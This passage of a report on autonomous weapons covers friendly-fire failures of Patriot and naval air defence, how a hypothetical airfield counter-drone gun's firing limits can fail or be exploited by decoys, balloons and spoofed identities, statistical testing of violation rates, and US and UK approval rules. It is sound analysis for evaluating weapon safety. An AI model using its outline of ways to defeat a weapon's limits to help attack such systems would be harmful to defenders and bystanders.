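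Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. According to Hawley, developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and crews' training never covered it. People assumed that operators would make up for the errors, but no one had tested this. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of everything else in the air.

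The inquiries led to several changes and proposals:

- The UK recommended an IFF check after take-off for every aircraft, and a cockpit warning that covers every way the Tornado's IFF can fail. By May 2004 it was carrying out its recommendations.
- The Defense Science Board called for a repair of Mode 4, protected corridors for returning aircraft, and more control by Patriot's operators.
- The US Army wrote new software and tried out a larger command post, so that two people in a van would no longer run an engagement alone.

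The Army's changes were not enough at first. Hawley reports that in the operational test of the new software, shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still far too common. He also says the crew had under ten seconds to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, while the British inquiry puts it at about a minute. If he is right, asking the crew to think harder would have helped little.

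### Changed conditions and unfamiliar objects

Patriot's designers prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which a largely automatic system makes sense. In Iraq, it faced a few missiles among thousands of friendly aircraft. A learned classifier can also fail when conditions differ from those it was prepared for. Its error rates are measured on particular pictures and radar tracks, and they may no longer apply after the first snow, a change of camera or the arrival of a new kind of drone. This can't be detected from the classifier's scores alone, because it calculates them in the same way as before.

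Human crews have the same difficulty in a new and crowded theatre. The cruiser USS Gettysburg reached the Red Sea area on 18 December 2024, and within days it had shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier Harry S. Truman and narrowly missed another. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the errors to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members speaking up when a decision looks wrong) on the cruiser. Equipment was also to blame; Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that key systems had been failing for weeks.

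In March 2026, during the war with Iran, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired by mistake while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. The shootdowns show that friendly aircraft with modern IFF remain at risk two decades after the Patriot losses, although they are evidence about people and their equipment under pressure rather than about recognition software.

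Classifiers have the most trouble with objects that belong to none of their classes. Many give the classes they know confidence scores that must add up to 1, so a classifier with no paraglider class can label a paraglider "bird, 0.92", which removes the protection of limit 3.

Engineers can add a separate test for unfamiliar objects. One kind measures how far a new track lies from the training examples. Another compares the outputs of several separately trained networks and treats disagreement as a sign that the object is new. Either way, the gun holds fire when the result passes a set level, which is another threshold with its own errors. Suppose the test catches 90% of unfamiliar objects and wrongly rejects 5% of familiar ones. The gun would then ignore about 10 of the 200 attack drones and still classify one paraglider in ten as a bird or a drone. The test also relies on what the sensors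 measure, so an unfamiliar object with an ordinary radar echo looks familiar.

### Decoys and deliberate deception

An enemy looks for what causes the classifier's errors and repeats it, so an average error rate is a poor guide to how the weapon will perform in a fight. If the classifier mislabels 1% of attack drones because of an unusual wing shape, the enemy can build every drone with that wing. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can also make a neural network label it differently, if they are chosen for that purpose.

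Some tricks exploit the limits themselves. An enemy who knows the airfield gun's six limits could try these:

- Send three cheap decoys first. They use up the three engagements that limit 6 allows, and the real drone arrives before the tower makes a new declaration.
- Release balloons around the airfield. Limit 3 blocks fire near any object that the system can't identify, so a few balloons could disarm the gun.
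- Broadcast the identity of an expected flight from the attack drone. If the gun matches tracks to the list by their radio signal alone, limit 2 protects the attacker.

All three make the gun hold fire when it should shoot, which leaves the airfield undefended but doesn't directly make the gun kill anyone. The commander may be tempted to respond by loosening the limits, which would put bystanders in danger.

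Deception can also draw fire onto something harmless. The Harpy compares the radar signals it picks up with those in a database. A cheap transmitter that imitates an enemy radar could attract it, and the signal contains no information about who is standing next to the antenna. Limiting which signals the weapon may attack is therefore not enough to protect those people, but limiting where it may attack can protect them if somebody has checked that the area contains no civilians and civilians stay out of it.

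### Telling combatants from civilians

The British computer scientist Noel Sharkey considers the problem more fundamental for weapons that attack people. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, Sharkey (2009) wrote that two of the most serious ethical concerns about such robots are that they cannot distinguish combatants from non-combatants and cannot ensure a proportionate response. In a later article in the International Review of the Red Cross, Sharkey (2012) suggested a way towards prohibiting them.

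Additional Protocol I defines civilians mainly as people who are not members of armed forces, so it gives a programmer no list of features for a sensor to look for. It also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt, which an engineer needs to know to set τ.

When fighters are a small share of the population, even an accurate classifier can flag more civilians than fighters. Suppose five of the 1,000 people in a town are fighters, and a classifier rarely misses a fighter and wrongly flags only 1% of civilians, which is better than anyone has reason to expect for this task. It would flag about five fighters and ten civilians, so two thirds of the people it flagged would be civilians.

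Arkin replies that machines need only do better than soldiers, and that faster computers, more kinds of sensors and networks that combine views from many positions will eventually make this possible. The incidents over the Red Sea and Kuwait support the first claim, since people with good equipment also misidentify targets. The F/A-18 case is a reason for caution about the second, because the network did supply reports from several positions and they made everyone more certain of the same mistake.

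*The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, published by ICRAC, a committee that campaigns for robot arms control, records another reply from some authors, who maintain that even a limited ability to discriminate might reduce harm to civilians, and that human commanders will decide when to use such weapons and which kinds. This argument is persuasive for a weapon that attacks missiles over open sea, where there are few civilians and a missile's speed and path distinguish it from most other objects. It is weaker in a town, where the commander who switches the weapon on has no better information about each passer-by than the weapon will have.

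A robot can also wait for a better view, since it has no life to protect. Waiting helps when more data would settle the question, as it probably would have with the Tornado, but not when the difference is invisible, such as that between a farmer carrying a rifle to guard his animals and a fighter carrying the same rifle to an ambush.

Calibration has the same problem. Testers need hundreds of recorded cases with known answers to check whether "combatant, 0.95" is right 95% of the time. They can establish whether a track was a drone by recovering the wreckage. But lawyers who have seen all the footage may still disagree about whether a particular man was taking a direct part in the fighting, and without an agreed answer nobody can calibrate the score.

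## Testing how often the limits fail

To estimate how often a weapon will break its limits in use, testers put it through many encounters and count the violations. For the airfield gun, an encounter might be one drone attack, from the tower's declaration until the drone is down or has got through. Testers also count the times the gun doesn't fire when it lawfully could, because a gun that never fired would have no violations. The count includes failures of the radar, the clocks and the operator, which a proof about the software does not cover.

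### From single behaviours to the firing range

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to start with isolated components, such as a target detector and its camera, and to add parts until they are testing the whole system in realistic conditions. Methods that cover many situations rely on simplifying assumptions, while the most accurate tests are slow and expensive, so testers need both. A test programme for the airfield gun could have five stages.

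Engineers separately test each behaviour that can fire, giving it invented situations and checking what it proposes. Each case takes milliseconds, so they can test both sides of every limit. With six limits and three such behaviours, there are 36 cases. These tests find missing and mistyped limits.

Testers also send the governor faulty inputs, such as old time stamps, an empty flight list, or a certainty of 1.7, because some faults only show up this way. Suppose an error makes the distance to the nearest aircraft "not a number", a value that computers store when a calculation has no valid result. In most programming languages, "less than" and "greater than" comparisons with that value are false. A governor that blocks a shot if the distance is 300 metres or less will therefore allow this one. A governor that allows a shot only if the distance is more than 300 metres will block it. The two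 rules agree on every ordinary number, so tests with valid distances won't reveal the difference.

Testers can run the whole controller in simulation, with the behaviours, the coordination function and the governor working together against simulated drones and airliners. They can find bad averages, shared totals that exceed a cap, and counters that reset when a link drops. The guidebook describes simulations that run faster than real time and can cover trillions of scenarios.

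The next tests run the same software on the gun's own processor, and later with the real radar and barrel. In the guidebook, tests on that processor check whether decisions arrive in time. Suppose the governor takes 0.05 seconds to check a shot when the radar is tracking five objects, but 0.8 seconds when it is tracking sixty. With sixty objects, radar data that was half a second old when it passed the age check would be 1.3 seconds old when the gun fired.

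Testers can't safely fly an airliner past a gun firing live rounds, so on the range they combine the real gun and crew with simulated aircraft. This is the first stage of testing that measures how operators behave. If they take four seconds to halt the gun and a burst lasts two seconds, they can prevent the next burst but not stop the current one. Before the 2003 Iraq war, nobody had tested whether operators of the Patriot missile system could catch its errors.

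Operational tests follow in exercises or wargames. According to the guidebook, even tests of the integrated system may not reveal every behaviour that emerges when its parts interact.

### What a failed test looks like

If the gun has both a governor and behaviour-level limits, it can fail a test without firing. Suppose the engaging behaviour proposes a burst 7 degrees from the terminal and the governor blocks it. Testers record a defect because the behaviour's own limits should have prevented the proposal. If the gun had only a governor, they would count the block as a success.

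Testers can find a limit missing from one firing behaviour by presenting the same forbidden shot to all of them. Only the behaviour without the limit will propose to fire. In a test of the whole gun, a governor might block that shot, and the fault would then appear only in the log.

Refused shots need more interpretation. Suppose a drone crosses open fields during a declared attack and the gun holds fire because a gull is 200 metres from the line of fire. The perception system has identified the gull as a bird, but with a certainty of only 0.88, and limit 3 requires 0.9. The software followed the specification, so the commander has to decide whether the limit is too strict. If the gull was really 600 metres away and the software miscalculated the distance, the engineers have to fix the bug.

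To separate these cases, testers need to know which condition stopped the shot. Arkin's prototype governor reports the failed constraint. A behaviour that only returns the null response doesn't show which condition caused it, so engineers who build limits into behaviours should make each behaviour log that condition.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the gun violates a limit in a share p of encounters, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a violation is

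(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 |

The first row would apply to the two simulated missions of Arkin's group if the group had picked them at random.

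A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, two raise it to 6.3/n and three to 7.8/n. A test that tolerates one violation therefore needs about 4,700 trials to support a rate below 1 in 1,000. Testers have to choose the number of trials and the permitted violations in advance, because if they keep testing until the results look good, the stated confidence will be too high.

The bound is easy to misread as an estimate of the violation rate. A gun with no violations in 2,995 trials may have a true rate far below 1 in 1,000, but the trials can't show how far below. Even a gun with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of failing the test, with at least one violation in 2,995 trials.

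A gun that violates its limits too often can still pass if its manufacturer repeats the test enough times. If the true violation rate is 1 in 1,000, the gun has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a violation, and a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. A buyer therefore needs the results of every attempt. If engineers change the software after a violation, the earlier trials tested a different program, so the count should start again unless the engineers can show that the change could not have affected the other results.

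The guidebook also recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with earlier knowledge. If testers treat previous work as equivalent to 2,000 trials without a failure, they need only 995 more to bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000. But if the previous work consisted of easy simulations, that bound is wrong.

### Trials that resemble the use

The formula assumes independent trials. If the gun checks its limits ten times a second, a 15-minute attack produces 9,000 checks. All of them happen in the same weather and with the same radar, whether it is faulty or working, so even if all 9,000 decisions are correct, the manufacturer can count them as only one trial.

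The trials must also contain the dangerous situations as often as real use does. Suppose an aircraft comes near the line of fire in only 30 of 2,995 clean trials. Those 30 trials give a bound of 9.5% on the failure rate when an aircraft is near. At an airfield where half of all attacks happen with an aircraft nearby, limit 3 could therefore fail in almost 5% of all attacks. The bound of 1 in 1,000 applies only where aircraft are as rare as they were in the test.

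A test sample can't include attacks that an enemy has not yet thought of. Testers can ask a separate team to attack the gun and give the team time to learn from each failed attempt. This finds weaknesses, but the team's success rate depends on its skill and doesn't predict the rate in a war.

The more often armies will use the weapon, the lower its violation rate should be. One gun with 20 encounters a year and a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters would average one violation every 500 years, but an army with 500 such guns would average one every year.

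### Failure rates too low to test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argues that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs because they would require an impractical amount of testing. Civil aviation usually aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours (about 340,000 years) without a failure to show that software meets this target. Running a thousand copies at once would still take more than three centuries.

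Butler and Finelli examined two ways to avoid this much testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the failures that engineers find and fix, but they also need too much testing. Alternatively, engineers can write several versions of a program separately and assume that they fail independently. If two versions of a check each fail once in 1,000 encounters, independence would imply that both fail in the same encounter once in a million. But to confirm that figure, testers would need about three million trials without a joint failure, and the second version was meant to make that much testing unnecessary. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very low failure rates.

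In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood, a software reliability researcher at City University in London, similarly found that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), who worked at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, was more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he showed that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warned that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk.

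These views are compatible, since whether testing can work depends on the target failure rate. A simulator that can run 30,000 encounters overnight can test for a rate of 1 in 10,000. Running that many encounters on a range that manages ten trials a day would take over eight years, so nearly all the evidence for such a rate has to come from simulation.

Under the guidebook, testers can accept weaker evidence about a controller if a validated onboard monitor can prevent its unsafe actions. A governor could serve as this monitor for the gun, but testers would then need strong evidence about the governor, including evidence that it receives correct data.

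### More information from fewer runs

The guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and other conditions can combine in billions to trillions of ways. It recommends designed experiments, in which testers choose each run for the information it adds. One such design covers every pair of conditions.

Take four conditions with three settings each. Testing all the combinations takes 81 runs (3⁴), but these nine include every pair of settings from different columns:

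| Run | Light | Weather | Other traffic | Link to the tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | clear | none | working |
| 2 | day | fog | light aircraft | delayed |
| 3 | day | rain | airliner | down |
| 4 | dusk | clear | light aircraft | down |
| 5 | dusk | fog | airliner | working |
| 6 | dusk | rain | none | delayed |
| 7 | night | clear | airliner | delayed |
| 8 | night | fog | none | down |
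| 9 | night | rain | light aircraft | working |

If fog together with a delayed link always makes the gun violate a limit, run 2 will expose the fault. The tests will miss a fault that needs an airliner, fog and darkness together, because no run contains all three. Even if the gun violates no limit in all nine runs, testers learn very little about the violation rate, because they chose the runs to differ from each other rather than to match the mix of conditions at the airfield.

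#### Searching for failures

Another approach, adaptive stress testing, uses a learning program to search for ways to make the gun fail. The program controls everything in the simulation that the gun does not, including how the drone turns, how large the radar error is and when the link drops. It earns points for bringing an aircraft closer to the line of fire during a burst, and more for a violation. It loses points for unlikely events, because otherwise it would find only absurd failures, such as every sensor breaking at once. After many runs, it has learned which fairly ordinary events can combine to cause a violation.

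Suppose the search finds that the gun fires too close to an aircraft if three things coincide:

- the pilot turns early, as happens on 1 approach in 50
- the radar loses the aircraft for a moment, as happens in 1 encounter in 200
- the drone is on the far side of the aircraft, as happens in 1 encounter in 10

If these events are independent, they coincide in 1 encounter in 100,000 (50 × 200 × 10). The true violation rate must then be at least that high, assuming that the three figures are right and the combination always causes a violation. It could be higher, because the search may have missed other causes. A search that produces 50 violations in 1,000 runs does not imply a rate of 5%, because the program was designed to cause them. If the search finds no violations, engineers have some reason for confidence but cannot estimate the violation rate from that result.

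#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling does give an estimate of the rate. Testers make dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then correct for this by giving each run a weight:

weight = probability of the conditions in real use / probability in the simulation

The estimated violation rate is the sum of the weights of all runs with a violation, divided by the total number of runs.

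Suppose a crewed aircraft comes near the line of fire in 1 real encounter in 1,000. The testers put one in half of their 10,000 simulated encounters, so each of those runs has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The gun fires too close to the aircraft in ten of them. This kind of violation can't happen without an aircraft, so the estimate is

10 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.000002

or two in a million. With ordinary sampling, testers would need about 500,000 runs to expect even one such violation. Ten is still a small number to estimate from, and the 95% range runs from about one to four in a million.

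That range doesn't account for errors in the weights. If aircraft really come near in 1 encounter in 100, the true rate is about ten times the estimate. The method can also make other estimates worse. For example, the gun could fire towards the terminal when no aircraft are near, and the testers have halved the number of runs in which they could observe that failure.

### How simulations mislead

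A simulator reproduces the assumptions of the people who wrote it. If they gave each radar reading an independent random error, the errors average out within a second and the simulated gun tracks accurately, but a real radar in heavy rain may put an aircraft in the wrong place for ten seconds. However many encounters it runs, a simulator that doesn't include paragliders will never show how the gun responds to one.

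Testers can check a simulator by running the same cases on it and on the real system. The guidebook says that a mismatch usually points to a flaw in the simulator's models or assumptions, which engineers should fix before repeating the earlier runs. It also advises testers to use the simulator to choose which tests to run on the range, because they learn little from cases in which the system is already known to fail or to succeed easily.

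Range tests can't directly confirm a very low violation rate. In 200 trials, a gun with a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 98% chance of no violations, and one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has an 82% chance, so a test with no violations is weak evidence of which rate a gun has. Testers can learn more by comparing quantities they can measure in every trial, such as the radar's position error or the time from the decision to fire until the last round lands.

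Limit 3 shows why such measurements matter. Its distance of 300 metres is based on three seconds passing between the decision and the end of the last round's flight. Suppose the simulator also uses three seconds, but on the range one burst in 20 takes 3.9 seconds because the barrel is slow to settle. If the radar data is half a second old, an airliner flying at 70 metres per second could come 308 metres closer in the total of 4.4 seconds. In the simulator the gun would never break the limit, because the simulator and the limit use the same wrong time.

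Testers can also collect data at the airfield itself by connecting the gun's software to the live radar and camera, disconnecting the trigger, and recording when the gun would have fired. They have to run the software as if the tower had declared an attack. At 100 aircraft and birds a day, they would have 3,000 real sightings in a month, including some of objects that nobody thought to simulate. Few or none would be attack drones, but a month of this is better evidence of whether the gun would shoot at a microlight than any number of simulated flights. The same flying-club pilot may appear 40 times, however, and those flights are not 40 independent trials.

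### American guidance and the people who apply it

The US Air Force set up its Test Center in 1951, partly to standardise testing and reduce aircraft accidents, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). For most of the time since, testers could rely on a pilot or operator to adjust a weapon to unexpected conditions. With an autonomous weapon, testers have to find out whether it can make those adjustments itself.

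Official guidance on this is recent. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of autonomous systems and systems that use AI. In February 2025, the department added its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) list its subjects, including AI development, data and synthetic data, and were already inviting help with a second version. The guidebook on autonomous systems, which followed in September 2025, does not claim that its methods are enough to guarantee success.

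As the guidance grew, the department cut the staff who oversee operational tests. The armed services run these tests, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, checks them independently. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (Military Times, 2025) reports that he said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and that he expected to save $300 million a year.

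Before the order, the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 it was back up to 45 posts. These figures come from an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also records that the office oversaw 173 weapon programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 a year earlier. Some of the programmes it stopped overseeing had finished testing or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

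The remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, some in unfamiliar fields. They also feared that the services could use a fast-track route for buying weapons to avoid legally required tests. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). If the airfield gun were bought that way, with no special priority, it would have about a one in seven chance of outside scrutiny.

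GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but no confirmed case. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. Hegseth defends faster fielding by arguing that delay is also dangerous: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That argument is reasonable for a counter-drone gun if drones are already attacking the base. It is less persuasive for the gun's limits on whom it may kill, because the people in a passing airliner bear the added risk too.

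In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) call for new investment in both test staff and automated tools. As DOT&E's two previous directors, they have an interest in the office's survival, but they also know the work. Their successor, Amy Henninger, took office on 23 March 2026, according to DOT&E. Defense One (2025) reported that, as a nominee, she told senators she wanted automation wherever possible, though not at the expense of live testing.

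The department is also short of AI policy staff. In February 2026, its responsible AI division had filled three of ten posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), and 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan were still incomplete by April.

Outsiders also have less information about testing. By 31 July 2026 the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that asked for their return. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to piece together weaknesses from unclassified details, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, which cites the magazine Responsible Statecraft. That concern is reasonable for a list of conditions in which a gun fails to shoot down drones. But an enemy would learn much less from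 the number of trials, the number of violations and the mix of conditions, which outsiders need to judge a claimed violation rate.

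## Approving the weapon, overriding its limits and changing them

By the time the airfield gun is ready for use, its makers have proofs about the software, error rates for the classifier and records of thousands of trials. None of these alone justifies switching the gun on. The proofs hold only if the sensors supply correct data, and even a clean test record covers only the conditions tested. Whoever approves the gun has to judge the evidence as a whole.

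### An assurance case for the airfield gun

An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, the argument for that claim and the evidence behind each step. Engineers break the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each one directly with a proof, a test or an inspection.

For the gun, the main claim might be that, at this airfield and with this version of the software, it fires at something it should not in fewer than 1 in 1,000 declared attacks. The argument for this claim needs five smaller claims.

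| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The six limits suit this airfield | links from each clause of the law and the orders to a limit or a named person; a month of recordings with the trigger disconnected | a kind of aircraft that nobody considered |
| 2. The software keeps to the limits | a proof over all 64 cases; a model check of the engagement counter | a difference between the program that engineers checked and the one on the gun |
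| 3. Nothing else can fire the gun | inspection of the wiring and the software permissions | a maintenance connection that bypasses the governor |
| 4. The sensor data are accurate enough | error rates for this airfield's mix of traffic; clock tests | fog, or a new type of drone |
| 5. The operator can stop the gun in time | timed trials with ordinary crews | a crew that trusts the gun too much |

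This layout shows what a new finding affects. In the firing-range example, slow bursts let an airliner come 308 metres closer before the last round landed. That undermines claim 1, because limit 3 allows for only 300 metres. The proof behind claim 2 is still correct because the software obeys the limit, even though the limit is too short. Engineers can lengthen the distance to 350 metres and redo only the evidence that depends on it.

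Even if the approvers are 95% sure of each of the five claims, and their doubts are independent, they can be only 77% sure that all five are true (0.95⁵).

The people who write an assurance case usually want the weapon approved, and the case can become a formality. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, a type of assurance case, was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The approvers should therefore give the weapon's assurance case to someone with no stake in the result and ask them to find its weakest claim.

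### Approval under Directive 3000.09

The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless the weapon belongs to an exempt category.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers | the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
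| Human judgement | the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
| Testing | plans exist for verification, validation and realistic tests | tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Later changes | no separate item | the forces can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and they monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use |
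| Law | preliminary legal review | completed legal review |

The approvers must also verify that the design limits each engagement to a time and area that match what the commander and operator intend. If the weapon can't finish within those limits, it must end the engagement or get the operator's input before continuing. Limit 5 on the airfield gun, the 15-minute limit, meets the time part of this requirement.

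Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that fire only at materiel and defend staffed installations, vehicles or ships against urgent or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that fire only at materiel and defend deployed vehicles or vessels with nobody on board
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel

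The airfield gun arguably falls outside the second group and needs the senior approvals, because the directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An operator who needs four seconds to halt the gun can't stop a two-second burst, which is enough to bring down an airliner. The department requires a written record of why a weapon is exempt, and any such record for this gun should include the measured reaction times.

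A weapon that is exempt from the senior approvals still has to go through verification, validation, testing and a legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the approvals for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

### Legal reviews and the British rules

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon that the department buys or modifies.

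A lawyer reviewing a rifle need not assess how targets are chosen, because the soldier's training and orders govern that. The airfield gun's software makes part of the choice, so the lawyer also needs to know its error rates and the conditions under which testers measured them. The same gun may be lawful at a remote airbase but unlawful next to a flying club.

Article 36 leaves each state to review its own weapons and does not require it to publish the result. No outside body checks whether a review took place.

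The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. In November 2024, its Ministry of Defence issued the first part of Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), a directive on dependable AI in defence. JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, the reduction of bias and harm, and reliability. It makes named senior officers responsible for applying these principles in their parts of the ministry.

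Britain's JSP 936 applies to systems that use AI, while the American Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous weapons. An autonomous gun that ran entirely on hand-written rules could therefore fall under the directive but not JSP 936. A program that uses machine learning to plan ammunition deliveries would fall under JSP 936 but not the directive.

### The American rules in December 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September for updating Directive 3000.09. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending. It is unclear whether the department has issued it since, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should first check that it is still in force.

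For weapons like the airfield gun, a memo on counter-drone weapons may matter more. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the announcement by the department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Under the memo:

- Lawyers generally have 10 days for a review once they have the necessary information.
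- The armed services don't repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- An official who denies a request to use a counter-drone weapon must document the reasons and send them to a joint task force.
- If an official has not acted within 30 days, the applicant notifies the secretary's office.

The memo treats delay as an operational risk and allows conditional approvals when tests show a low or manageable risk, but it does not authorise violations of the law. Ten days may be enough to review a well-documented gun of a familiar type. However, the announcement mentions written reasons only for denials, which gives a busy official a small incentive to approve. The "corrected copy" that Vincent reported in November is probably a version of the same memo.

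The department is also reorganising how it buys autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sought a path to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, and a buying process with rapid testing and fielding, in an order of 30 September described in National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that Project Agincourt's leaders had set the first deadlines. A Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with authority over operational tests. Under that bill, the organisation that wants a weapon would help to judge it, which would make an independent reading of the assurance case more important.

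Congress could put limits into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, the House narrowly passed its version of the bill in July. Democrats blocked the Senate version the same month in protest over the war with Iran, and it had made no progress when Congress adjourned for the November elections. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include such safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

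#### The dispute with Anthropic

AI suppliers can also try to set limits. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. President Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued.

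NSPM-11 supports Hegseth's position. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

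Part of what the memorandum demands is ordinary change control. If a supplier could alter a weapon's software remotely, the weapon in use might no longer be the one that officials approved. But this risk doesn't justify stopping a company from refusing, before any contract exists, to supply AI for a particular use.

### Critics and defenders of the reviews

Human Rights Watch (2023) and a Harvard Law School clinic want transparent reviews, few waivers, and binding national and international law. They note that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. The directive is also only a policy, so a new administration can rewrite it without asking Congress.

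Its central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is also vague. Just Security points out that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that in 2016 the US mission to the UN described the vagueness as deliberate because the right level depends on the situation.

Defenders reply that the procedure is demanding in practice. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, called the senior review "incredibly rigorous". Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision added no major new limits, but that its flow chart and working group turned a vague process into one officials could follow.

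A Pentagon official quoted in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The 2023 directive contains no such rule, so the official was describing current practice, which can change. The report also describes a new targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 without public disclosure. The doctrine suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

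The defenders are right that one fixed level of human judgement would not suit both a gun that shoots at missiles and a robot that searches houses. But when the standard varies by weapon, outsiders can judge a decision only by its reasons, which the department doesn't routinely publish. It could at least publish how many weapons it reviews, rejects and exempts by waiver each year, so that the public would know whether reviewers ever reject one.

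### An override that can fire the weapon

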